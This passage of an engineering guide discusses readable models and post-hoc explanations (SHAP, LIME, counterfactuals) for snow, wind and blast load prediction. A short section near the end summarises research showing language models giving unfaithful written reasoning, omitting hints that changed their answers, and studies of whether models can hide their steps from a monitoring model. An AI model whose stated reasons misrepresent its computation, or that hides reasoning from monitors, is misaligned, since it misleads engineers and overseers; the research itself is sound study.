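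An Explainable Boosting Machine fits a model of this form with small decision trees. It resembles XGBoost, except that each tree for a one-input curve may use only that curve's input. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023), a medical paper, describes the method. For a snow model, the program would start from the constant and calculate the error left at each training example. It would fit a small tree to those errors using altitude alone, and add a small fraction of that tree's output to the prediction. It would then do the same with exposure alone and slope alone, and repeat the cycle. The fraction is so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters. Because none of these trees mixes inputs, the program can add all the altitude trees into one curve and print it. It can also detect pairs of inputs that explain some of the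 remaining error, and add terms for them.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model predicts the snow load on a pitched roof at a windy site in the hills.

| Term | Value (kPa) | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | Compare it with the average load in the training data |
| Altitude | +0.6 | Read the altitude curve at the height of the site |
| Exposure to wind | −0.2 | Find out whether trees or new buildings will shelter the roof |
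| Roof slope | −0.3 | Confirm that snow can slide off |
| Prediction | 1.1 | Add the terms |

Suppose the drawings show snow guards, which are rails that hold snow on the roof. The model has no input for them, but the checker can see that the −0.3 for slope is only valid if the snow can slide off. The checker should replace it with the slope curve's value for a flat roof rather than delete it, because a value of zero represents an average roof. If the flat-roof value is +0.1, the load rises by over a third, to 1.5 kPa. The checker can also see that no term covers snow drifting against a parapet, so the designer must calculate the drift separately.

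Adding terms is a doubtful assumption for snow. ASCE 7 multiplies the ground load by factors for exposure and slope, so a steep roof reduces the load by more where the ground load is larger. At a low site with an altitude term of −0.7, the invented model would give 1.0 − 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.2 kPa, but a snow load can't be negative. A developer can fix this by fitting the logarithm of the load, so that the terms multiply. The checker therefore needs to know whether the curves show the load or its logarithm.

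Engineers can also easily read too much into a single curve. Altitude and winter temperature are correlated, so the data give a fitting program limited information for separating their effects on snow load. Cycling slowly through the inputs during fitting reduces this problem but does not remove it. The predicted total may be accurate even if the split between two such inputs is partly arbitrary.

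### What a physical constraint guarantees

A developer can also force a model to obey a physical rule, for example that the load may never fall as the wind speed rises. In a model made of trees, the program can reject any split that breaks the rule. With a neural network, the developer can add a penalty to the training error whenever a prediction breaks the rule, but this only discourages violations, and only at the points the program tests. The surest method is to leave the known physics outside the model. If the model predicts only the pressure coefficient and the ordinary wind equation supplies the V², doubling the wind speed will always quadruple the load.

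A constraint by itself does not make a model readable. An XGBoost model that obeys the wind-speed rule still has hundreds of trees, although the checker has one less thing to test. The constraint also does not make the predicted loads correct. A model that returned 1 kPa at every wind speed would satisfy the rule, and so would one that halved every load.

The rule that predicted load must never fall as wind speed rises may also be false for the structure in question. Wind passing a slender chimney sheds eddies from alternate sides, and the chimney sways most when the frequency of the eddies matches its natural frequency. At a somewhat higher wind speed, the sideways load can be smaller. A model that follows the rule must then be wrong on one side of the peak or the other. A requirement that includes such a constraint should state which structures the constraint applies to.

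### Readable models in recent research

Several published studies in structural engineering use Explainable Boosting Machines to model how members behave near failure. *Estimate Deformation Capacity of Non-Ductile RC Shear Walls using Explainable Boosting Machine* (2023) uses one to estimate how far concrete walls can deform. In *Explainable Boosting Machine for Structural Health Assessment*, Shamszadeh, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used one to estimate how close a cracked concrete beam is to failing in shear. Their model takes the width of the largest diagonal crack on the beam's surface, along with properties such as the beam's depth and reinforcement, and gives its estimate as a percentage of the ultimate load.

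This evidence concerns capacity and doesn't directly bear on predicting wind or snow. The model's typical error (root mean square) on test data was 10.40%. If that means percentage points, as the output suggests, a beam that the model puts at 70% of its ultimate load could easily be at 60% or 80%. In the model, the deeper of two beams with equally wide cracks is further from failure. An engineer can check this against mechanics. Cracks in a deep beam tend to be further apart, so each one opens wider under a comparable load.

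Wind is harder to fit into this form because the pressure on a building depends on the whole pattern of air around it, not just a handful of numbers. *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (Alishiri and Arzani, 2026) extends the additive idea to such patterns. The model takes a field, such as the air speed at every point in an area, and returns a number or another field. Each output is a weighted sum over all the input points. The weights are built from a fixed library of mathematical functions, and one regression finds how much of each to use.

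Because the whole model is a sum, Alishiri and Arzani can divide the input area into quarters and calculate each quarter's contribution, and the four contributions add up to the exact prediction. For a façade beside another building, this could show how much the air in the gap between them contributes to the predicted pressure. Alishiri and Arzani tried the method on blood flow and unsteady aerodynamics. The regions where the flow changed most sharply usually contributed most, and three post-hoc methods broadly agreed.

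The model's developers removed a nonlinear step from an earlier version to keep the sum exact, and they acknowledge that this trades some expressive power for explainability. The quarters show where a contribution comes from but not why. A designer also has no measured airflow around an unbuilt building, so someone would have to simulate it, and the simulation may already give the pressures.

### Publishing the output as a reviewed map

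A developer can run a model once for every location and publish the results as a map or table. Engineers then never use the model directly, and reviewers can examine its output before anyone designs with it. ASCE 7-22 provides its ground snow loads this way. Wagstaff and colleagues (2023) confirm in *Adaptive Mapping of Design Ground Snow Loads in the Conterminous United States* that regional additive models produced the maps. The random forest converted snow depth to load in an earlier step.

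To test the forest, Bean and colleagues took about 46,000 yearly records from six station networks and put roughly half in a test set. They split the records by station, so the forest was tested on stations it had not been trained on. It had the smallest error overall, and its predictions were not consistently too high or too low. *Creating a Universal Depth-to-Load Conversion Technique for the Conterminous United States* (Wheeler, Bean and Maguire, 2021) reports that the forest was competitive in every region and network, whereas the older methods did well only in some.

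For 20 inches of snow, the 1997 formula gives a load of 16.4 psf and a formula from the Colorado mountains gives 24.7 psf. The random forest's predictions follow the 1997 formula almost exactly in the valley at Salt Lake and the Colorado formula at Brighton, a nearby ski area.

The research cited for tolerating an opaque conversion with unbiased errors, however, drew overwhelmingly on mountain stations. Bean and colleagues also compared 50-year loads from measured weights with those from converted depths at the mostly airport-based stations that better represent towns. The two often disagreed, in both directions, whichever conversion they used. They had little data for this comparison and recommend more study. They also warn that any smoothing model tends to narrow the spread of yearly loads, which could make estimates of extreme loads too low.

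Additive models estimate the loads between stations. Each model covers one ecological region and uses at least 150 stations, and a weighted average blends neighbouring models near their borders. The team compared five mapping methods by dividing the stations into ten groups and predicting each group's loads from the other nine. The table gives the average size of the error in psf.

| Method | One model for the country | Regional models |
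|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 8.51 | 6.43 |
| PRISM, a method from climate mapping | 8.33 | 6.94 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 16.8 | 8.44 |
| Kriging, a statistical interpolation | 15.3 | 9.24 |
| Average weighted by distance | 28.9 | 18.3 |

The median error of the regional additive models was 2.35 psf, so a minority of large errors accounts for much of the 6.43 psf error. Accuracy was somewhat worse in the mountain states. Even so, engineers now have far better documentation of accuracy than before. Bean (2018) noted that little had been written about the accuracy of the methods behind earlier state snow loads.

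These tests cover the conversion and the mapping, but they cannot confirm the final load, because the mapping test compares the map with loads that the team itself estimated at the stations. *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022) reports that the target for an ordinary building is about one failure in 30,000 years, while the snow records are all well under 150 years long. Estimating such rare loads therefore requires judgement. Bean and colleagues capped the parameter that controls how extreme the rarest winters can be, which affected 256 of 9,715 candidate stations, and dropped 23 stations whose loads were "simply too high to be tolerated". Both choices tend to lower the mapped loads, and a reviewer can find and dispute them because they are in print.

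Publication also let people weigh the consequences. For two metal buildings in Baltimore, where the load rose sharply, Maguire and colleagues estimated that total cost would increase by about 1%. Oregon replaced its own snow map with the national one after the state's structural engineers' association, a technical committee and a state board reviewed the change.

A proposal to the Washington State Building Code Council (2024) points out that the online tool uses a single elevation for each half-mile square. In steep country, a building may stand well above or below that elevation, so the load can be far too high or too low. The proposal sets thresholds for this difference of 10% of the site's elevation and 300 feet, and exempts differences under 100 feet. A checker can apply this test with a topographic map and no knowledge of the model. CALBO, the association of California's building officials,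 reports that some requirements more than doubled. It also says it is unclear whether officials in the mountains could keep setting loads from their own site studies.

According to STRUCTURE magazine, the database still returns a load for case-study regions on high peaks, but with a warning that the value is outside the range of elevations measured nearby.

A map does not show the reason for any one number. An engineer who signs as Matt (2025), in *Snow Load*, a thread on the American Society of Civil Engineers' forum, had a county roof load of 100 psf and an ASCE 7-22 ground load of almost 500 psf, and asked how to find out where the second figure came from. Some of the gap comes from different definitions. The standard's basic factor of 0.7 converts 500 psf on the ground to 350 psf on a flat roof. The new loads also include the safety margin that designers used to add by multiplying by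 1.6. If the county load follows the older practice, that factor would raise it from 100 psf to 160 psf.

The remaining difference is still more than a factor of two. The regional additive model would show how much of the mapped load comes from elevation, temperature, precipitation and location, but the map shows only the total. A developer who publishes a map from an additive model could also publish the terms for each location. These terms matter to the engineer because Bean and colleagues disclaim responsibility for errors and leave it with the builder or designer in charge.

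### Whether readability costs accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box on every prediction, because an explanation that did would itself be the model, and nobody would need the black box. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some predictions, and the user cannot tell which. She concludes that, for decisions with serious consequences, people should use a model that needs no separate explanation.

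Rudin also argues that a model whose workings can be read need not be less accurate. If many different models fit a set of data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. In her leading example, from criminal justice, a few rules based on age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as a proprietary black box. She accepts that finding a simple model can take more work.

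The usual objection to readable models is that they do worse on complicated problems. Alishiri and Arzani, who build such models themselves, write that these models may be less accurate on complex data and miss interactions between inputs. This matters especially for loads, because a roof designed for a load that is 20% too low is more dangerous than one designed for the correct load, even if only the low prediction can be explained.

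The depth-to-load comparison tests the dispute on actual loads. Across all the test stations, the forest was the most accurate and the single tree was slightly less so. At the mostly airport-based stations, the 1997 formula did best and the forest was a close second. An engineer working only near towns would have lost no accuracy by using that one-line formula. Colorado had already combined a valley formula and a mountain formula, weighting them by elevation. Bean and colleagues rejected that approach for the whole country because choosing the right formula for each place would have taken more knowledge of local climates than they had. The forest's main attraction was therefore that it replaced local expertise, and it improved accuracy as well. Their comparison did not include an additive model, so it is unknown whether one would have matched the forest.

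An additive model had the lowest error in the mapping results. This seems to support Rudin, but none of its four rivals was a black box of the kind she criticises, so the results do not show what accuracy a black box might have added. They do show a trade-off between accuracy and readability among additive models. Using regional models instead of a single national one cut the average error by about a quarter, but it replaced one set of curves with dozens. Near a regional border, a checker has to read two or more sets and work out the weight given to each.

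This supports trying a readable model first when the inputs are a short list of measured quantities, as they are for ground snow. It gives much less support for doing so when predicting pressures that vary across a façade in disturbed air, where there is no comparable test and more reason to expect interactions between inputs.

For the high-rise in the specimen requirement, the firm could ask the supplier to fit an additive model to the same data and report both models' errors on the same held-out buildings. The report should show errors separately for the highest suctions and for predictions that were too low, because an average can hide both. Suppose the XGBoost model underestimates the worst suctions by up to 8% and the additive model by up to 10%. The designer could cover the difference by raising the additive model's loads slightly. The client would pay for somewhat stronger fixings,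 but the checker could follow the load calculation term by term. If the additive model instead underestimated the worst suctions by up to 30%, the firm would do better to keep the XGBoost model and put its effort into checking the loads.

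## Explaining a prediction after the model has made it

If the firm keeps the XGBoost model, the designer still has to record which inputs raised or lowered each governing coefficient. A second program has to work this out by running the model many times with some inputs fixed and others varied. The usual choice is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to calculate Shapley values.

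### How a Shapley value is calculated

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the members according to what each one adds. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the prediction as the winnings. The share of input i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that group. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. *Machine learning enabled design of sustainable alloys considering real world constraints* (2026) defines f(S) as the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. To estimate it, the program holds those inputs at their values for the case being explained, lets the others vary as they do in the data, and averages the model's outputs.

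An engineer can do the calculation by hand if the model has only two inputs. Suppose a model predicts peak suction from the location on a roof and the wind angle, and it gives −3.0 (an invented figure) for one corner at one wind angle.

- Knowing neither input: −1.15, the average over the whole building and every wind
- Knowing only the location: −2.0
- Knowing only the wind angle: −1.35
- Knowing both: −3.0

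What the location adds depends on whether it comes before or after the angle, so the method averages the two orders.

| Order | Added by location | Added by angle |
|---|---|---|
| Location first | −2.0 − (−1.15) = −0.85 | −3.0 − (−2.0) = −1.00 |
| Angle first | −3.0 − (−1.35) = −1.65 | −1.35 − (−1.15) = −0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1.25 | −0.60 |

The shares add up to −1.85, the difference between the average of −1.15 and the prediction of −3.0. The formula gives the same result because, with two inputs, its first bracket equals 1/2 for both groups.

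Five inputs can be ordered in 120 ways and form 32 groups, and the program has to calculate f for each group. With 20 inputs there are more than a million groups, so analysts usually approximate the values, as *Data-Driven Insights into Jet Turbulence* (2025) notes. For models made of decision trees, a version called TreeSHAP uses the trees' branches to calculate the values quickly.

By itself, the angle accounts for −0.20 and the location for −0.85. The remaining −0.80 comes from the combination of this wind angle and this corner, and SHAP splits it equally between the two inputs, which brings the angle's value to −0.60. The suction that the corner would lose in an average wind is −1.00, because the model's average for this corner over all winds is −2.0. Engineers can easily mistake the −0.60 for this figure. An extension of SHAP reports the joint part separately, and a supplier who has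 the ordinary SHAP values for a tree model can usually produce it.

The shares also depend on the starting average. If the developer averaged over points on the roof alone, the calculation would start from a stronger suction than −1.15, and the location would get a smaller share of the same −3.0. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026), an atmospheric study, used 2,000 background samples to set its average and warns that the sampling adds uncertainty to the shares. An explanation in a design file should state which data the average covers.

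### An early study of wind pressure

Meddage, Ekanayake and colleagues (2022) applied SHAP to wind loads in *Explainable Machine Learning (XML) to predict external wind pressure*. As far as they knew, nobody in wind engineering had used such methods before. Their data came from wind-tunnel tests in a Tokyo Polytechnic University database, on a flat-roofed model building 120 mm high, 160 mm wide and 240 mm deep, surrounded by identical models in a regular layout. The tests combined six densities, with buildings on 10% to 40% of the site, with five wind angles from 0° to 90°. Each of the 30 cases has readings from 256 pressure taps, which are small holes connected to sensors, for a total of 7,680 records.

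The models' five inputs were the wind angle, the density and the tap's three coordinates. The models predicted four pressure coefficients for each tap: the mean, the size of the fluctuations, the peak suction and the peak positive pressure. Meddage and colleagues trained a single decision tree, a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 400 trees on 25 of the cases, and tested them on the other five. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the test records that each model explained, and the typical error (root mean square) of the best model.

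| Coefficient | Tree, R² | Forest, R² | XGBoost, R² | XGBoost, typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.061 |
| Fluctuation | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.024 |
| Peak suction | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.250 |
| Peak positive pressure | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.170 |

(The running text of the paper gives 0.88 and 0.94 as the scores of the tree and XGBoost for peak suction. In the paper's own table, those scores belong to the mean.)

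All three models did worst on peak suction, the coefficient a designer needs for roof cladding. The measured peak suctions average −1.16, so a typical error of 0.250 is about a fifth of the average. Part of the error comes from the measurements. Each peak is the single worst reading in one 18-second run, and Meddage and colleagues explain that a rare eddy from a neighbouring building can cause it. A model cannot predict from the five inputs when such an eddy will arrive.

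Meddage and colleagues had hoped to read the single decision tree directly, but it grew to 14 levels, of which they print the top three. The first split tests whether the tap's coordinate along the building is at most 0.958 times the building's height from the centre, which in effect separates one end wall from everything else. The next splits use wind angle and the other horizontal coordinate, and then density. The researchers found that a rule with so many conditions joined by "and" gave no simple relationship between inputs and pressure, so they turned to SHAP.

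They may have given up on the tree too soon. With only five inputs, the 14 conditions on a path reduce to a lower and an upper limit on each input. A checker could read those ten numbers and look up the training records that fall within the limits, because the tree's prediction is the average of those records. The whole tree would be too large for anyone to take in, as it may have had up to 3,200 leaves (each had to hold at least two of the 6,400 training records). The tree's R² for peak suction was 0.81, lower than XGBoost's, so a readable path would explain a less accurate prediction.

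Meddage and colleagues explain XGBoost's predictions at two pressure taps, one three-quarters of the way up a wall and the other at a corner of the roof. They use SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction and draws each input's contribution as an arrow towards the prediction being explained.

| Tap and coefficient | Average | Wind angle and density | Prediction | Effect of the inputs |
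|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, mean | −0.2188 | 45°, 0.15 | 0.53 | All raise the pressure |
| Wall, mean | −0.2188 | 67.5°, 0.20 | 0.08 | Angle lowers it; horizontal location and density outweigh the angle |
| Wall, mean | −0.2188 | 0°, 0.20 | 0.37 | All raise it, by less than at 45° |
| Roof corner, peak suction | −1.148 | 22.5°, 0.30 | −2.12 | Distance along the building deepens the suction most; density reduces it |
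| Roof corner, peak suction | −1.148 | 67.5°, 0.20 | −1.66 | Angle reduces the suction; density deepens it |
| Roof corner, peak suction | −1.148 | 0°, 0.20 | −3.0 | Angle deepens the suction; density matters less |

The signs in these explanations are easy to misread. Suction is negative, so an input with a positive share reduces the load on the roof. The starting value of −1.148 is the model's average over the whole building, so a tap in the middle of a sheltered wall would start from the same value. Meddage and colleagues misread it as evidence of the intense suction at roof corners.

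These local explanations are more useful to a designer than the global ones in the same study. Over the whole building, the wind angle ranks third of the five inputs for mean pressure, with an average share of 0.04, and Meddage and colleagues found no consistent direction for its effect. This is expected, since a change in wind angle that reduces the load on one wall increases it on another. On the first wall alone, the angle ranks second, and an angle of 90° always lowers the pressure.

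The reported figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. Meddage and colleagues chose how many cases to hold out by trial and error. R² ranged from 0.32 to 0.94 as they varied the number from 27 down to 3, and they settled on five because it gave the highest score. Some of that variation is expected, because a model trained on three cases has little to learn from. But choosing the split with the best score tends to produce a higher score than the model would get on new buildings. The five held-out cases also have densities between 0.15 and 0.30, so the test didn't cover the sparsest or densest layouts.

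Many of the paper's predictions of peak suction were off by more than 20%, and even for mean pressure, XGBoost's average error along the building's centreline was 29.8% in one of the five test cases. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that such models can estimate any of the four coefficients with an error below 20%.

The height, width and depth of the building never changed, so Meddage and colleagues left them out of the inputs. These dimensions therefore have no Shapley values. If a designer used this model for a building twice as tall, SHAP would still divide the whole prediction among location, angle and density, and the chart would not show that height was missing. Meddage and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model would need dimensions, roof shape, wind speed and turbulence.

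### Whether agreement with physics shows cause

The explanations agreed with accepted wind engineering, and Meddage and colleagues conclude that this confirmed the "causality" of the predictions. A companion study of pitched roofs, *Interpretation of Machine-Learning-Based (Black-box) Wind Pressure Predictions*, also credits SHAP with providing causality. Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues write more cautiously that explanation methods are often not meant to be causal, and they list causal methods among the field's unfinished work.

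A Shapley value explains only the predictive model's output. In the wind-tunnel study, there is good reason to think the real pressure depends on the inputs in much the same way, because the experimenters turned the scale model and changed the spacing of its neighbours while keeping the oncoming wind the same.

Dense city districts tend to have rougher terrain upwind, which slows the wind. If the records had come from instrumented buildings in real cities, a model without an input for terrain would attribute the terrain's effect to density, and an engineer would probably find that explanation sensible. Even in the wind tunnel, denser layouts have narrower gaps between buildings, so the share of the prediction attributed to density does not show whether density or gap width matters.

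Agreement about the direction of each input's effect also doesn't show that the predicted load is the right size. If all the model's predictions in the worked example were halved, the average would become −0.575, the shares would become −0.625 and −0.30, and the prediction would become −1.5. Every input would still push the prediction in the right direction and the ranking would be the same, but the designer would specify fixings for half the suction.

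Engineers can also find agreement rather easily once they have seen the result. On an isolated flat roof, the worst suction at a corner usually comes with an oblique wind, which rolls up a vortex along each edge. In the three roof cases above, the worst predicted suction came with a wind at 0°. The surrounding buildings may have changed the flow, or one unusual gust may have struck during an 18-second run. Meddage and colleagues present the 0° case as the worst combination for a windward corner and do not discuss the oblique wind. An engineer who had written down beforehand that an oblique wind would be worst would have had a discrepancy to investigate.

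Another mistake is to treat an input's share as the accuracy the model would lose without that input. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* distinguishes the two. SHAP describes a model that is already trained. To measure what an input contributes that no other input can replace, the developer has to remove it, retrain the model and compare the errors.

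Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues blur this distinction in one of their demonstrations, which concerns structural response, not loads. They trained a neural network on 720 simulated highway bridges to predict how far the columns sway in an earthquake. Seven of the 12 inputs were measures of the shaking, and one of these, average spectral acceleration, had a mean share of about 0.4 standard deviations. They infer that losing this input could change the predicted sway by about that much. But the other six measures describe the same earthquakes, so a network retrained without it might lose very little accuracy.

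A designer can still use the comparison with physics to reject a model. If SHAP showed that the model predicts more suction at a tap in the centre of the roof because the tap is far from an edge, the designer would have good reason to stop and ask the supplier about the data.

### Blast and neighbouring buildings

In *Use of explainable machine learning models in blast load prediction*, Widanage, Mohotti and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to explosions. They simulated about 600 blasts against rigid structures with a validated numerical model, then trained a decision tree, a random forest and an XGBoost model on the results. XGBoost was the most accurate, at 98%. SHAP showed that its predictions followed the principles of blast physics, and Widanage and colleagues conclude that the models are accurate and reliable for predicting blast loads.

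The 98% measures agreement with the simulation, so it cannot reveal errors in the simulation itself. The figure's meaning is also unclear, because the study's error measures were R² (adjusted for the number of inputs), root mean square error and mean absolute error, and none of these is a percentage accuracy. If the figure is an R² of 0.98, predictions of individual loads could still be wrong by much more than 2%.

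The agreement with blast physics is to be expected, because the training data came from a program that solves the equations of blast physics, and a model that fits those data well will nearly always show the same trends. SHAP can confirm that the model learned these trends, but it provides no evidence that the simulation matches a real explosion in a street.

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning-enhanced aerodynamic characteristic analysis of bluff bodies under interference effects*, studied interference, the effect of buildings on the wind loads of their neighbours. They simulated the airflow around groups of three blocks in 140 layouts and 24 wind directions, 3,360 cases in all, and compared eight kinds of model for predicting the overall wind forces. A random forest did best, with an R² of 0.962 for these forces and up to 0.974 for pressures at points on the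 surface. The team then used SHAP to measure how much the wind angle and the neighbours' positions contributed to the predictions, both across the dataset and in single layouts.

This is close to the question in the specimen requirement, where a lower building stands beside a high-rise, but the simulations were two-dimensional. They modelled air moving around the blocks in a horizontal plane, as if every building were infinitely tall, so they left out flow over roofs and height differences between neighbours. Ke and colleagues offer the method for early-stage design, where an architect might use it to sort through layouts before paying for a wind-tunnel test.

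A neighbour may shield a building, funnel wind through the gap or disturb the air with its wake. Ke and colleagues' flow analysis found that these mechanisms act together and that no single one accounts for the loads. If SHAP assigns a share of −0.4 to a neighbour's position, that number combines all three effects, and a designer cannot tell from it how much each contributed. A designer who has to write down a physical mechanism, as clause 3 of the specimen requires, would have to get it from pictures of the simulated flow.

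The three studies come from overlapping teams. Meddage is also an author of the blast study, and K. T. Tse is an author of both wind studies. The studies' similar methods are therefore weak evidence that researchers in general have found SHAP the best choice for loads.

### What other methods can answer

SHAP also dominates the wider field. In the review that Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues posted in August 2025 and have since published in a journal, almost all the representative studies of materials and components used it, as did more than 95% of those on whole structures. Both wind studies in the review's table used only SHAP. About 13% of the component studies also drew dependence curves, and about a quarter of the structural studies used a curve method or LIME.

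Most authors use only one explanation method, and Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues ask for systematic comparisons. They describe a comparison by Mangalathu and colleagues, who studied earthquake damage to bridges in California. Only SHAP, of the methods tried, could explain individual predictions, but Mangalathu and colleagues still recommended using more than one method. The methods can also rank the same inputs differently.

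LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the black box near one prediction. The program changes the inputs slightly, records the black box's outputs and fits a straight-line relation to them, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original case. For the roof corner, the result might be that suction falls by 0.2 for each 10° of wind angle away from 0°. A designer can use this rate to judge the effect of a small survey error in the building's orientation. The result depends on how much the program changes the inputs. A tree model's output moves in steps, so tiny changes may have no effect, while large ones include winds that produce a different flow.

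Dependence curves show how the prediction changes as one input varies across its range. To plot partial dependence on wind angle, for example, the program sets the angle to 0° in every record, averages the predictions, repeats this for each of the other angles and joins the points. This can create combinations of inputs that never occur. Accumulated local effects, a related method, avoids most of them by measuring how predictions change over small steps in angle, using only records that already lie near each angle.

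Averaging either curve over a whole building can hide the trend at a single panel. An engineer can show that trend by rerunning the model for the panel at each angle with everything else fixed, which produces an individual conditional expectation curve. The checker does the same under clause 4 of the specimen, and it requires no special software.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for the smallest change in the inputs that would bring the predicted load below a chosen value. In the predictions of Meddage and colleagues, for example, suction at the roof corner falls by 45% when the wind direction changes from 0° to 67.5° at a density of 0.20. The suction coefficient goes from −3.0 to −1.66.

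The designer cannot choose the wind, so a counterfactual that lowers the load by changing the wind direction is useful only if the building can be rotated on its site and one wind direction clearly dominates the storms. A useful search would be restricted to things that somebody can change, such as the height of a parapet or the distance to a new neighbouring building, and the model would need these as inputs. For safety, it is more important that a checker asks what plausible change would raise the load. A later assessor will also want the answer if someone demolishes the building next door.

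Explanation by example shows the engineer the measured training records most similar to the case being checked, or those that most influenced the prediction. These lists can differ because an unusual record may affect predictions for cases quite unlike it. For the −3.0 at the roof corner, the natural comparisons are the readings at the same tap, in the same wind, at densities of 0.15 and 0.25, both of which were in the training data. If those readings were −2.8 and −3.1 (invented figures), they would support −3.0 without relying on the model's trees. If they were −1.5 and −1.7, the checker would need a very good reason to accept the prediction.

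Of these methods, showing similar training examples is closest to how engineers already justify an unusual load, which is by citing tests on similar buildings. The examples also reveal when the model had no training data near the design, because even the nearest record will be visibly different. However, the supplier has to release the records and may refuse.

Some models take in or return a whole field of pressures, with thousands of points and no short list of inputs to rank. One way to explain such a model, described in *Data-Driven Insights into Jet Turbulence*, is to identify coherent structures in the flow, such as a single large eddy, and calculate a Shapley value for each. The other is to calculate a value at every point and map the results. *Assessment of non-intrusive sensing in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning* (2025) did this for water flowing in an open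 channel. The model predicted the water's velocity from the pressure and friction on the channel bed. The maps showed that it relied most on the pressure, so missing or corrupted pressure readings would harm its predictions most.

For a façade, such a map could show that a predicted suction near a corner depends mainly on the air in the gap between the building and its neighbour. *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (2026) sensibly requires that engineers be able to match the highlighted areas to flow features they already use in design reviews. In its aerodynamic model, which did not concern buildings, the highlighted areas included the front, where the air comes to rest, and the rear, where the flow breaks away from the surface. A wind engineer would look for the same features on a tower. Highlighted areas that match no flow feature would suggest that the model is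 relying on a chance pattern in its data.

### Reasons written by a language model

Clients can find any of these outputs hard to understand, and a language model can turn them into prose. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) does this for predictions of building energy use, not structural loads. It also shows Shapley breakdowns for one correct and one incorrect prediction. Both breakdowns give each input's share of the prediction, and only a comparison with the true value shows which prediction is wrong.

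Having a language model explain the shares in prose adds the risk that it will state causes the shares do not show. Given a share of −1.25 for location, it might write that vortices at the roof corner cause the suction. This is good wind engineering, but it comes from the language model's training text. The predictor does not model vortices and would have returned the same −1.25 if the true cause were a faulty sensor. The designer should keep the table of shares beside the prose and mark which sentences go beyond it.

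The problem is more serious when the language model supplies both the load and the reasons. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested faithfulness by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

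Engineers often give such hints. A designer who asks a chatbot for the uplift on a roof and adds "we were expecting about 30 psf" may get a derivation that arrives at about 30 psf without mentioning the remark. It is safer to leave the expected value out of the question, or to ask again without it in a new conversation and compare the answers.

A language model's explanation of its arithmetic can also differ from the computation it performed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When the model was asked how it got 95, its answer described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

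Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that on tasks hard enough to require written steps, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a second model that read those steps. A long load calculation may be that hard, but a quick estimate of a snow load probably isn't. Newer models have replaced most of those tested in these experiments, and none of the experiments involved predicting a structural load, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a designer's chatbot will do today.

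When a load is calculated from the building code, it hardly matters whether the model's explanation is faithful to how it produced the number, because the checker can look up every value in the calculation. If the model used a calculator, the record of its inputs is better evidence than any explanation it writes afterwards. But if the model gives a wind coefficient for a roof in the wake of a tower and justifies it with a paragraph about turbulence, the checker has nothing to look up. The physics in that paragraph may be sound even if the model didn't use it to produce the coefficient.

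## Testing whether an explanation is sound

A paragraph about turbulence, a chart of Shapley values and a smooth dependence curve can all look right to an engineer and still mislead. To find out what has gone wrong, the checker has to keep apart three claims that papers often merge:

- The explanation matches the model. If SHAP credits suction to the wind angle, then changing the angle in the model changes the prediction.
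- The model matches the data. Its predictions come close to measurements that the developer kept out of training.
- The data match the physics. The measurements are right, and each input stands for the cause that an engineer takes it to stand for.

Five tests, roughly in order of effort, help to show which claim fails.

| Test | What to do | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanics | Write down the expected sign and shape of each input's effect, then compare | Suction falls as the wind speed rises, and no known mechanism accounts for it |
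| 2. Second opinion | Repeat the explanation with another method and another reference dataset | An input changes sign or rank, and the change of method or data does not account for it |
| 3. Small changes | Alter the inputs by about as much as they might be wrong | The prediction hardly moves, but the credit shifts to a different input |
| 4. Retraining | Train the model again with a new random seed and slightly different records | The new model is as accurate but credits a different input |
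| 5. Removal | Change the value of the top-ranked input, then retrain without that input | The prediction stays put when the value changes |

Anyone who can run the model can do the first three tests and half of the fifth. Retraining requires the original data, so the requirement for a commercial tool has to oblige the supplier to retrain the model before the purchase.

### Comparing the explanation with mechanics

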